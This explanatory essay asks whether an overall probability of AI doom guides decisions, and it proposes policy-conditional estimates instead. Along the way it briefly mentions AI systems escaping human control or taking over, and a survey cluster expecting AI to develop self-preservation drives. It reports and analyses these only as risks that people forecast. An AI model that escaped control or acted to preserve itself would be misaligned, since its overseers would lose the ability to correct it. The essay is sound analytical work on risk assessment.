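# Is an overall probability of AI doom useful for decisions, and what could replace it?

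## What an overall doom probability states, and what would make it relevant to a decision

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. The term began on internet forums around 2009 and reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. People who build AI now give such figures in public. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

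An overall doom probability is one person's estimate of the overall chance of AI doom, taking into account whatever companies, governments and researchers may do about the danger. Someone who expects a strict treaty to arrive in time will therefore give a lower figure than someone who has the same views about the technology but expects no treaty.

### Subjective probability

The reference entry *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that a p(doom) of 20% expresses how strongly one person expects doom, not how often doom followed in comparable cases. An insurer can work out what share of houses burns down each year by counting houses and fires, but nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI. Although the word "doom" suggests inevitability, p(doom) is the probability that catastrophe happens, not that it is bound to happen.

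People usually interpret an overall doom probability as a fair betting rate. Someone who gives an event a 20% probability thinks $20 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. They would buy the ticket for less or sell it for more. Nobody would be left to pay or collect after extinction, so a comparison works better than a bet. Someone whose probability of doom is 20% is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones.

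People can have different betting rates, but each person's rates must be consistent with one another. Suppose someone counts every AI takeover (AI systems gaining lasting control against human wishes, whether or not people die out) as an existential catastrophe, but gives 30% to takeover and 20% to existential catastrophe. At those rates she would pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI takes over, and sell for $20 a ticket that pays $100 if there is an existential catastrophe. She then loses money whatever happens. The trades leave her $10 down. If AI takes over, the two payouts cancel, and if there is no catastrophe, neither ticket pays, so she loses $10 in both cases. If a catastrophe happens some other way, she owes another $100.

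Consistency of this sort rules out some combinations of probabilities but doesn't determine which estimate is right. One person can be consistent at 1% and another at 60%, and the outcome will not show which of them judged better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extinction can occur after a low estimate and survival after a high one.

Public estimates of the probability of AI doom vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who also calls such figures a wild guess, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Researchers also disagree widely. In a December 2024 survey cited in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You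 Trust on AI Doom?*, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their estimates for extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1%, 10% and 25%.

### Which event, by when, and on what condition

Some of that spread comes from people answering different questions. Consider an invented forecaster with one fixed set of beliefs. She sees a 40% chance that someone builds advanced AI, here meaning systems at least as capable as people at nearly every kind of work, by 2040, and an 80% chance by 2100. Once such systems exist, she gives 20% to an AI takeover, and she expects everyone to die in half of the takeovers. She gives a further 10% to humanity's losing most of its potential by another route, for instance under a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. She counts every takeover as an existential catastrophe and assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after the AI arrives. Her answers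 are then:

| Event | By 2040 | By 2100 | If someone builds advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| AI takeover | 8% | 16% | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe of any kind | 12% | 24% | 30% |

In conversation, people could take any of the nine numbers as her p(doom). The largest is seven and a half times the smallest, although all nine reflect the same beliefs.

Actual usage varies in the same ways. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen et al., 2026) defines P(doom) as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. One of the largest surveys of AI researchers asked instead about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent's 10% might be nearly all extinction or nearly all disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language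 models to the same question. Their median answer of 10% also doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment.

A comment under King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives an example of two people misunderstanding each other because they define doom differently. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that people will probably lose control of their future. Bob replies that his is 5% and that building AI is worth the risk, but he is counting only deaths. He thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it in exchange for the technology. Alice concludes that they disagree about what will happen, but they actually disagree about whether disempowerment would be acceptable, which neither percentage measures.

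Time spans are just as easy to lose when a claim is repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but the summary above the L.A. Times article has "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The difference matters because a constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% over ten years gives only about 4% over the first four.

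The best evidence of how dates and conditions affect real forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. In a scenario of slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median forecast was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median forecasts were 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest of these forecasts is 125 times the lowest, although all six are for the same event.

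Changing the event also has a large effect on the estimate. The same panel's median was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. None of these figures is a p(doom). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that even the death of billions is not extinction if some people survive.

The conditions that matter most here are those about human behaviour. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and named no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure covers only futures without those measures, so it is not an overall probability of doom and can't be compared directly with Irving's. Someone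 who accepted the 70%, but saw a 50% chance of measures that would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at 40%.

### Expected value and decision relevance

Decision theorists usually use expected value to turn a probability into a choice. For each option, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability if one takes that option, then add up the results. A ticket with a 20% chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $20, which is the fair price given above. In the choices below, a future without catastrophe is worth 100 units and a future with catastrophe is worth 0. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of the future is 100 × (1 − p).

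A number is relevant to a decision when a plausible change in it would change which available option is best. If the same option ranks first at every plausible value, the number does not matter to that choice, however much it affects a person's mood or the expected value of the whole future. The same probability can therefore matter to one decision and not to another, depending on the options.

Suppose a foundation can fund either a programme of inspections at AI companies or a research grant, at equal cost. Two of its advisers, Anna and Ben, disagree about the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if the foundation funds neither. Anna puts it at 10% and Ben puts it at 60%. (An overall probability of doom would already include some chance that the foundation acts.) Both advisers think the inspections would remove a fifth of the baseline risk, whatever its size, and the research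 would remove a tenth.

Anna estimates that inspections would lower the risk from 10% to 8% and research would lower it to 9%. Ben estimates that inspections would lower it from 60% to 48% and research to 54%. Both rank inspections first, so their disagreement about the overall risk doesn't affect the grant. The ranking is the same for any risk p above zero, because the expected value with inspections exceeds the expected value with research by 10p units.

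Suppose a medical programme replaces the research grant. It does not change the risk of catastrophe, but it makes a future without one 5% better, worth 105 units instead of 100. The expected value is 100 × (1 − 0.8p) with inspections and 105 × (1 − p) with the medical programme.

| Project | Expected value for Anna (10%) | Expected value for Ben (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 92 | 52 |
| Research grant | 91 | 46 |
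| Medical programme | 94.5 | 42 |

Anna now prefers the medical programme, and Ben still prefers inspections. Both projects yield 84 units at a risk of 20%. That level is the risk threshold for this decision, because the medical programme is the better choice below it and inspections are the better choice above it.

Whether Anna should spend time refining her 10% depends on what other probabilities she finds plausible. If they run from 5% to 15%, the medical programme is the better choice throughout, so the exact figure doesn't matter. If they run up to 30%, the range crosses the threshold and the figure does matter. The example assumes that both advisers agree on what each project would achieve. In practice, whatever convinced Ben that the danger is so large might also change his view of how well inspections work. He and Anna could then rank the projects differently for reasons that can't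 be seen from the 10% and the 60% alone.

In some real disputes the probability seems to make little difference to the decision, and in others it seems to matter a lot. One reader replied to Hanania that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either chance should be lowered by a few orders of magnitude. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, however, favour a global ban on superintelligent AI above all else because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it. The essay *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* rejects their book's thesis. It gives a 2.6% probability that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) kills or disempowers everyone, and perhaps another 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. If doom is nearly certain, a ban gives up almost nothing in expectation, since hardly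 any future with superintelligence is good. A ban would need a stronger case if the risk is only a few percent, because it would then give up a great deal.

People often raise the question of relevance together with three separate complaints. The first is that the term is vague, since by King's count it can refer to more than a dozen probabilities with different dates and conditions. The second is that the estimates are unreliable, because they rest on very little evidence and mostly reflect ignorance, as Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. The third is that the number marks group loyalty, and King calls it a "shibboleth" of the people who worry about existential risk.

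All three may be true, but fixing them would not make the number relevant. Even with an exact definition, excellent evidence and no audience to impress, Anna and Ben would still choose inspections over research at both 10% and 60%. But a rough estimate can be enough for a decision. If Ben knows the risk is above 20%, he can choose inspections over the medical programme without knowing whether it is 45% or 75%.

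## The argument that the total does not tell anyone what to do

Some critics argue that an overall doom probability would not tell anyone what to do even if it were exact. The argument developed in posts and comments on internet forums, and its four premises come from different people:

1. A choice depends on the difference between what follows from each option. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, where he asks for "action-conditional doom", the probability of catastrophe given a particular action.
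2. The total averages over everything people may do and adds together all the routes to disaster. The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread objects that a single figure merges how hard it is to handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with how competently humanity will handle it.
3. People with the same total can hold opposed models of the problem. This is another of Yudkowsky's points.
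4. Moving the total within its plausible range leaves the list of worthwhile projects unchanged. The forum user harsimony argues this in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, nobody can decide what to do from the total alone, but it could still be part of what they need to know. Similarly, a traveller can't choose between the train and the plane from the distance alone, but the distance still matters. The argument needs premise 4 to show that the total is unnecessary.

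### Harsimony's argument and Yudkowsky's complaints

In harsimony's view, the probability of existential catastrophe from AI this century is plausibly above 1%, while the probabilities for nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers seem to be below 1%. A 1% risk would be enough to make AI the most important existential risk, so finding out where the figure lies between 1% and 99% "doesn't change priorities much". The figure also matters little for choosing projects, because people should try as many approaches as possible, and quickly. Harsimony asks readers to name a project they would exclude if the risk were 1–10% but include if it were 90–99%.

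Carl Shulman, who works on setting priorities, replied that credible estimates would be extremely valuable for budgets and for deciding whether to race. Another commenter, Dagon, agreed that precision beyond an order of magnitude probably doesn't matter, but said that people don't agree on the order of magnitude. The risk might be 1% over ten years or over eighty, or closer to 0.1%. Harsimony agreed that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" was a better way to put the claim, which is a concession because 1% and 99% are almost two orders of magnitude apart.

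One of harsimony's supporting calculations also fails. According to harsimony, cutting the risk from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, raises the expected value of the future tenfold. If that value is proportional to the chance of survival, only the cut from 99% to 90% does so, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The cut from 10% to 1% is also nine percentage points, but it raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, a gain of a tenth.

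In his thread, Yudkowsky makes five complaints about the overall probability of doom. First, people need the probability of doom given an action. Second, people with the same number may have wildly different models. Third, the numbers are rough log-odds (logarithms of the odds p/(1−p)), and forcing intuitions into that form may distort a person's thinking, so he doesn't force himself to do it. Fourth, most people lack the basic training in calibration and prediction markets needed to state such a number meaningfully. Fifth, people use the number socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which doesn't help them think calmly about the factual questions, whose answers should add up to a guess only at the very end.

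Only the complaints about actions and models are part of the argument about decisions. The other three, like the earlier complaints about unreliable estimates and group loyalty, are about how people arrive at the number and use it. Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

Another forum user, Orthonormal, replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit himself with his essay "Death with Dignity", which described humanity's chances in log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for changes in the log-odds and that he had never tried to give an absolute number in it. He was making the same point as premise 1, that a choice should depend on how far an action moves the probability.

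### What the same total can hide

Premise 1 follows from choosing by expected value, and few people dispute it. But it leaves the level of risk in the calculation. Under Dagon's rule, donors multiply the risk by the change they think they can make, so the same inspections would prevent more risk on Ben's estimate than on Anna's.

An invented case illustrates premises 2 and 3 together. Carla and David both put the total at 20%. Carla thinks 18 of the 20 points come from AI systems that escape human control, and 2 from a small group that uses obedient AI to seize power permanently. David assigns 2 points to escape and 18 to a seizure of power. A government proposes to move all advanced AI work into a single secure state project. Carla and David agree that this would halve the risk of escape and double the risk of a permanent seizure of power. Carla's total would fall from 20% to 13%, and David's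 would rise to 37%. Carla should therefore support the project and David should oppose it, even though they started with the same total and agree on its effect on each risk.

Published estimates include many totals but few breakdowns of this kind. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the total into four component probabilities and notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate them. Even people who defend asking for a total accept part of the objection. One commenter under Yudkowsky's thread calls the probability of AI takeover "a totally reasonable question", but adds that it is "downstream of the decision-relevant variables". The commenter finds it more useful to consider the probability of a bad outcome given particular facts about misalignment and a particular strategy for reducing the risk.

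Another commenter compares the total to an arithmetic mean. If two people at a party tell each other that their averages are "seven", they will probably think they agree, even though they may have averaged entirely different numbers. Before the exchange, they at least knew they were ignorant of each other's numbers.

The same total can also hide disagreement about when the danger will arrive. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts what people have said about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Two speakers argued that if the danger is centuries away, action now is unlikely to affect it and later generations will be better placed to act. Someone who reasons this way could give a high total with no end date and still recommend waiting, while someone else with the same total might expect the dangerous systems within five years and want immediate action.

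In practice, though, a person's probability of doom is related to their model of AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and want advanced AI sooner. People in the other see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation, and they put more weight on precaution. Respondents who wanted advanced AI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who would never build advanced AI averaged 1.8.

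*The Economics of p(doom)* associates the "tool" view of AI with a low p(doom) and the "agent" view with a high one. If that is right, a very low or very high number is decent evidence of which view someone holds, though two people who both say 20% may have little in common. The evidence for this link is limited, because only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and fewer than a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers.

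### Shapira's reply and the Tegmark–Ball debate

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, defends asking people for their probability of doom. He grants that if nearly everyone's estimate lay between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would waste a debate. But more than a third of his guests either dispute whether such a probability makes sense or give a figure he considers crazy, such as 0.1%. The question may therefore yield only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer. Shapira calls it a "high-order bit", after the leading digit of a binary number, which affects the number's value most.

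Shapira's example is a debate that Doom Debates published in November 2025, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark, an MIT professor, wants to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan, opposes the ban. Tegmark put his probability of doom above 90%. Ball said his was "0.01% or something like that", which Shapira later rounded to about 0.1%. Shapira concluded that their policies were "totally downstream" of these probabilities, and that if the two men agreed on 25% or 40%, they would start proposing very similar policies.

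Tegmark and Ball were answering Shapira's question about what would happen with no additional regulation, so neither figure is an overall probability of doom. Tegmark's figure was for a loss of control, and Ball's was for AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people. Tegmark later said he was "actually quite optimistic", because he doesn't expect China to allow a race to superintelligence and thinks US security officials may come to see it as a threat too, so his overall figure would be lower than 90%. Giving the risk under a specific policy, as Yudkowsky wants people to do, made the debate clearer.

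It is harder to say whether the numbers caused the disagreement about policy, though a gap this large could do so on its own. Suppose both men agreed that a licensing system would halve the risk. It would remove at least 45 percentage points on Tegmark's figure and 0.005 percentage points on Ball's. Almost any serious drawback of licensing would then be worth accepting on Tegmark's figure but not on Ball's.

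But Ball has other reasons for opposing a ban. He thinks a law that defined superintelligence would also prohibit many beneficial systems. He expects industries and workers threatened by AI to use a regulator to block it. He also fears that licensing would make tyranny "substantially likelier" by leaving a powerful technology in the hands of a small group. He would not even support a law that only had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model would take over the world, though its results wouldn't worry him. Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons research was a real threat, but he also said that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

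Some of Ball's position depends on the probability. He told Tegmark that the evidence didn't show that the benefits of advance regulation outweighed its drawbacks, and he accepted that liability law handles improbable but enormous losses badly. A higher estimate could change his mind on both counts. Whether it would bring him closer to Tegmark depends on why the estimate rose. Ball gives a low figure partly because he expects that AI companies would recognise a model that could overthrow the government, and would withhold it and call the authorities. If he learned that companies can't recognise such models, his probability would rise and he would have a reason to want tests before release.

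Suppose instead that "doom" includes permanent dictatorship, as Tegmark suggested during the exchange, and that Ball came to think dictatorship 25% likely. He would then have a stronger reason to oppose licensing. Shapira's prediction that the two men would converge at 25% is therefore right if the danger is that companies miss dangerous models, but wrong if it is dictatorship. The number may still be a good guide to which side someone is on, but it would take a new belief about companies, regulators or AI systems to change that person's side.

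Asking for someone's probability of doom is a useful way to start a conversation, even if the number itself has no effect. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking people who build AI at the leading companies. An answer below 1% suggests that the person doesn't know the arguments, so the conversation should start with those. If the answer is 80%, the conversation can go straight to what someone in that job should do. The post calls the number "not very useful" between two people who already know the subject, and says they would do better to discuss how the world might survive.

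### Which action changes, and at what level

In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, Mo Putera challenges both sides to say which concrete actions depend on the estimate and how precise it must be. Knowing whether the risk is above or below some threshold might be enough, or people might need the order of magnitude or something more precise.

Putera's model for a good answer is a post about AI timelines and governance. The post listed actions that depend on when advanced AI arrives and showed that, for those actions, people only needed to know whether it would arrive before or after about 2030. Putera wanted similar thresholds for p(doom) and made up an example. If p(doom) is below 2%, a country should race to build advanced AI with less concern about accidents. Between 2% and 10%, it should keep racing as a last resort. Above 10%, it definitely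 should not race. He notes that Shulman, in replying to harsimony, named decisions but gave no such thresholds.

If the total does not tell anyone what to do, the effort people put into refining it is harder to justify. Putera gives the example of the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who raised his estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10%. Putera could not tell whether this changed any of Carlsmith's recommendations. Carlsmith concluded that the risk is disturbingly large, which would have been true at either figure.

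Harsimony's claim that the list of projects stays the same also needs support, and it is plausible only for some projects. Shapira himself, in another episode of his show, discusses AI policies that would be worth having at every level of p(doom). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise suggests that when nobody can estimate the probability precisely, people can ask which measures stay effective across the plausible conditions. For example, Tegmark's and Ball's estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 9,000, but both men can, without changing their estimates, support rules that require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Ball worked on such rules, and Tegmark praised the government's work on biosecurity.

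DNA screening costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. But when a project would give up something valuable in a future that would have gone well anyway, its place on the list depends on the level of risk. The global ban that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favour is such a project. It is a reasonable answer to harsimony's request for a project that people would include if the risk were 90–99% and exclude if it were 1–10%. It only partly answers Putera, because it names the action but not the level of risk that would justify it. That level depends on how much of the danger the ban would remove and what people would lose by waiting, and people can disagree about both.

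Harsimony also assumes there is enough money for every promising project. A donor who can fund them all has no need to rank them. When the budget is fixed, the donor's choice between projects can depend on the level of risk, as it did with the inspections and the medical programme.

### Researchers, funders, companies and states

How much of the argument holds depends on who is making the choice. Individual researchers can usually ignore the part of premise 2 about people's own options. If a researcher's career would change the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, the overall probability is almost the same as what it would be if they did nothing. But the total still combines different routes to disaster, and a researcher has to pick one to work on. Carla would study how to keep AI systems under control, and David would study how to stop people from misusing obedient ones. Once someone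 has decided to work on AI risk, premise 4 is close to true. A commenter under harsimony's post compares humanity to a person in a car with no brakes heading for a cliff, who only needs to know that the chance of dying is large enough to worry about.

For a funder, premise 4 holds within an AI safety budget if each project removes a fixed share of the risk. It can fail when the funder compares AI with other causes. Harsimony's ranking relies on AI risk being above 1% and every other existential risk being below 1%, so a funder who puts AI risk at 0.1% may rank the causes differently. A funder comparing causes needs to know the order of magnitude of AI risk, and may need a finer estimate if the alternatives are close.

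A company decides whether to build or release a system. The overall probability also depends on what its competitors do, so it can be high even if the company's own decision would change it very little. *The Economics of p(doom)* observed in 2025 that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had mentioned estimates of about 10–25% while their companies continued to develop AI at full speed. Harsimony thinks that in a perfect world, a 1% chance of extinction would make companies very cautious. The executives' behaviour shows that a high estimate is not enough to predict what a company will do, but it doesn't show that the level of risk is irrelevant to what a company should do. An executive whose estimate is 20% may keep building if they expect a rival to take the company's place, but may want to halt if they think that stopping would make rivals stop too.

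A state can ban a technology, license it or negotiate a treaty, so its options can change the risk far more than a researcher's can. Premise 4 is weakest here because the state can choose a ban. Premise 2 is strongest because the overall probability already includes a forecast of what the state will do. Suppose forecasters give a low probability because they expect a treaty. If an official then drops the treaty because the probability is low, the low probability is no longer justified.

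## Risk conditional on what people do

If forecasters give a low probability of doom because they expect a treaty to work, an official who drops the treaty because the probability is low has misread the forecast. The same mistake can happen in conversation. Some people give a low probability because they expect companies and governments to slow down as superintelligence gets closer. They think charging ahead would obviously be very dangerous, and they trust humanity not to do it. A listener who hears only the low figure may conclude that nobody needs to slow down, which is the opposite of what the speaker believes.

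The speaker's figure may well be an accurate forecast, but the speaker assumed restraint when making it. Anyone deciding whether to race needs to know how dangerous racing would be, and can't work that out from this figure.

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* allow for the efforts he expects humanity to make to reduce it, because leaving them out would overstate the chance of a catastrophe. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove before they pull the trigger. His estimates would be about twice as high under business as usual, so nobody can use them to argue for carrying on that way.

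### Splitting the total by policy

To keep the danger apart from the forecast of what people will do, a forecaster can list the policies people might follow, give each a probability, and estimate the risk under each. If the list covers every possibility and no two policies can both happen, the overall probability is a weighted sum:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(catastrophe | policy) × P(policy)

The bar means "given", and the sum runs over all the policies on the list. Elena and Farid, two invented forecasters, consider three policies. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is the chance that people follow the policy, and the second is the risk of catastrophe if they do.

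| Policy | Elena | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 20% × 70% = 14 points | 70% × 16% = 11.2 points |
| National licensing | 30% × 15% = 4.5 points | 20% × 24% = 4.8 points |
| Treaty that halts development | 50% × 3% = 1.5 points | 10% × 40% = 4 points |
| Overall probability | 20% | 20% |

Elena thinks advanced AI is very hard to control and that a halt would give researchers time to learn how to control it. Farid thinks developers who work in the open will control their systems fairly well, whereas a halt would drive the work into secret military projects. They disagree about how likely each policy is, how dangerous it is and how much it adds to the total risk, yet both put that total at 20%. A government that could choose among the three policies would sign the treaty if it used Elena's figures and leave developers alone if it used Farid's.

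Elena's total depends heavily on her expectation that humanity will slow down. Suppose officials hear her 20%, find it tolerable and rule out the treaty. The chance of no new rules is then 40% and the chance of licensing is 60%, so her total rises to 37%.

If officials base their decision on the overall probability, there may be no correct figure to give them. Suppose an official promises to sign the treaty if the published forecast is at least 25%, and to refuse otherwise. Everyone accepts Elena's view that the risk is 3% with the treaty and 37% without it. If the forecasters publish 3%, the official doesn't sign and the risk is 37%. If they publish 37%, the official signs and the risk is 3%. Any other forecast is also wrong, because the risk after publication is always either 3% or 37%. The two conditional figures stay correct whatever the official does, and comparing them is enough to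 decide whether to sign.

Funders face a milder version of this feedback loop. When the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, critics objected that the fund's grants, and even the prize, would lower that risk. A high estimate would lead to more spending, which would make the estimate too high. One commenter proposed estimating the risk "as things stand", with little further progress on AI safety or governance. That removes the loop, but it also assumes little progress by everyone else. A funder needs the baseline risk, which is the risk if it made no grants and everyone else acted as they probably would.

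A similar proposal in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* is to ask for the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions, and to keep that estimate separate from the overall probability. One commenter objected that developers will be using different techniques by then, so the estimate could greatly overstate the real danger. Listeners would also tend to repeat the estimate as a forecast of what will happen.

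### Choosing a policy and learning that others chose it

Even a conditional figure can mislead if adopting the policy is also evidence of how dangerous AI is. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the risk is 60% without a treaty and 30% with one. If it is easy, the risk is 4% without a treaty and 2% with one. Governments are more likely to sign after alarming failures, which are more likely if AI is hard to control, so suppose the chance of a treaty is 80% if AI is hard to control and 20% if it is easy. The risk is then about 24% given a treaty and 15% given no treaty, even though the treaty halves the risk in both cases.

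Someone who learns that governments have signed the treaty should put the risk at 24.4%, and someone who learns that they have refused should put it at 15.2%. The treaty looks harmful because its signing is evidence that AI is hard to control. A government still deciding whether to sign doesn't have that evidence, so it should keep the chances that AI is hard or easy to control at 50% each. The risk is then 16% with the treaty and 32% without it.

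The government should compare 16% with 32%, but the weighted sum uses 24.4% and 15.2%. So splitting a total by policy doesn't automatically give a forecaster the right figures for choosing a policy. Elena's and Farid's figures work for both the sum and the choice only if they would learn nothing about the technology from news of a policy.

Ord draws a related distinction about climate change. People's efforts lowered the risk by bringing emissions below what business as usual would have produced. Scientists also found evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, but in that respect the risk had been lower all along.

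### Fatalism

Some critics also accuse the overall probability of encouraging fatalism. Their example is the probability that you will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next 60 seconds. An onlooker could reasonably estimate it, but for you the question is whether you want to say it. Humanity likewise has some control over what happens with AI. Presenting the risk as a bare percentage makes the outcome seem up to chance, which gives nobody a reason to act.

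Their other example is a husband who tells his wife they have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years. She may take this as a sign that he isn't committed and answer with 14%, which alarms him, and the exchange could end in divorce. The couple would do better to discuss what might threaten the marriage, or to ask each other whether they want to stay married. The critics see the same danger when the head of a company or country predicts that rivals won't slow down, because the rivals may infer that the speaker doesn't intend to slow down either.

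The Zimbabwe example is the weaker of the two. People can forecast things they control, and someone typing alone in a room can correctly say that the chance they will speak is close to zero because they don't want to. A gloomy forecast also doesn't have to stop anyone from trying. The captain of a high school football team playing professionals can expect to lose and still look for every possible way to win. The objection holds only in that a forecast can make people forget they have a choice.

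The divorce example is stronger because stating the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose each of two companies will slow down if it expects the other to, and will race otherwise. A forecast of either outcome will be accurate if both companies believe it, even though the risk of catastrophe might be 70% if they race and 15% if they slow down. Telling them only that the risk is 70% may convince each that the other will race, whereas telling them both figures gives them a reason to agree to slow down.

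Another reply to the charge of fatalism is that hardly anyone has enough influence to change the risk much. One defender of the overall figure thinks it would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible choices. He accepts that international action would lower the risk, but even his greatest effort would barely change the chance of such action. His estimates conditional on his own choices would therefore nearly equal his overall estimate, and the same would be true for an individual researcher.

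Another commenter went further and concluded that almost nobody should care about AI risk if it is large, because almost nobody can change it. That doesn't follow, because even a tiny reduction in the risk can save many lives. If the catastrophe is extinction, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 of eight billion lives in expectation. A hundredth of that reduction saves 8,000, which would be a lot for one person to achieve.

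Critics also answer that individuals belong to groups that decide together, much as voters do. If 1,000 engineers could each change the risk by 0.01 percentage points and the effects simply added up, together they could change it by 10 points, though the combined effect might be larger or smaller in practice. A union or a legislature can decide openly as a group, and its members need to know the risk if the whole group acts.

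Some of the critics extend this argument to people who never communicate. If many people reason the same way, they will reach the same conclusion, so each should choose as if choosing for all. Sceptics reply that such connections are probably rare and weaken quickly as people's reasoning diverges. Nobody has shown how strong they are among people who work on AI, so the case for conditional figures is better made with groups that meet and vote.

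### The minimum policy that would prevent extinction

Yudkowsky's question about policy involves no numbers: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The post that reproduces his thread adds that "nothing" is an acceptable answer.

An answer can reveal much more about someone's beliefs than a percentage can. One commenter in the thread expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people in general) to lead quickly to superintelligence that nobody can control. The commenter's hopes depend on how expensive AGI is to build. If it requires models several orders of magnitude larger than today's, the commenter wants a permanent global halt that the United States and China enforce by military treaty. If a training run costing less than $50 million would be enough, the commenter thinks perhaps no policy would work.

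Discussing policies instead of beliefs can also settle arguments. Another commenter had argued fruitlessly with someone about the value of free speech, but they quickly agreed on what to do once he described the mechanisms he wanted on social media.

One objection to Yudkowsky's question is that it doesn't specify whose policy he means. It could be a United Nations treaty, American regulation, a funder's strategy or the private resolve of the 20 most important people at AI companies. Naming the actor fixes this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, gives the full text of a treaty that would delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The paper accepts that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during verification and impose costs on industry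 and financial markets, but still favors it over a race.

The same objector asked why there should be a single policy, since several measures might be enough together even if none is enough alone. Looking for a single sufficient measure could also draw attention to dramatic measures at the expense of realistic ones. Another commenter replied that a package of measures counts as a policy, which answers the first objection but doesn't address the concern about favoring dramatic measures.

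The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as prevention. Every policy leaves some risk, and Yudkowsky doesn't say whether he wants to reduce the probability of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. One commenter found this complaint unhelpfully intellectual, because a person asked how to fix a door can sensibly suggest replacing the hinge without giving a probability that the new hinge will work. Another replied that predicting the future is much harder than fixing doors. In 1920, for example, nobody could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for 50 years, but people could usefully have discussed which policies would best support peace.

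The answer can change completely with the level of risk that counts as prevention, even if a person's beliefs about AI stay the same. If prevention means a risk below 20%, then by their own figures Elena needs at least national licensing and Farid needs no policy at all. If it means a risk below 10%, Elena needs the treaty, and no policy on the list is enough for Farid.

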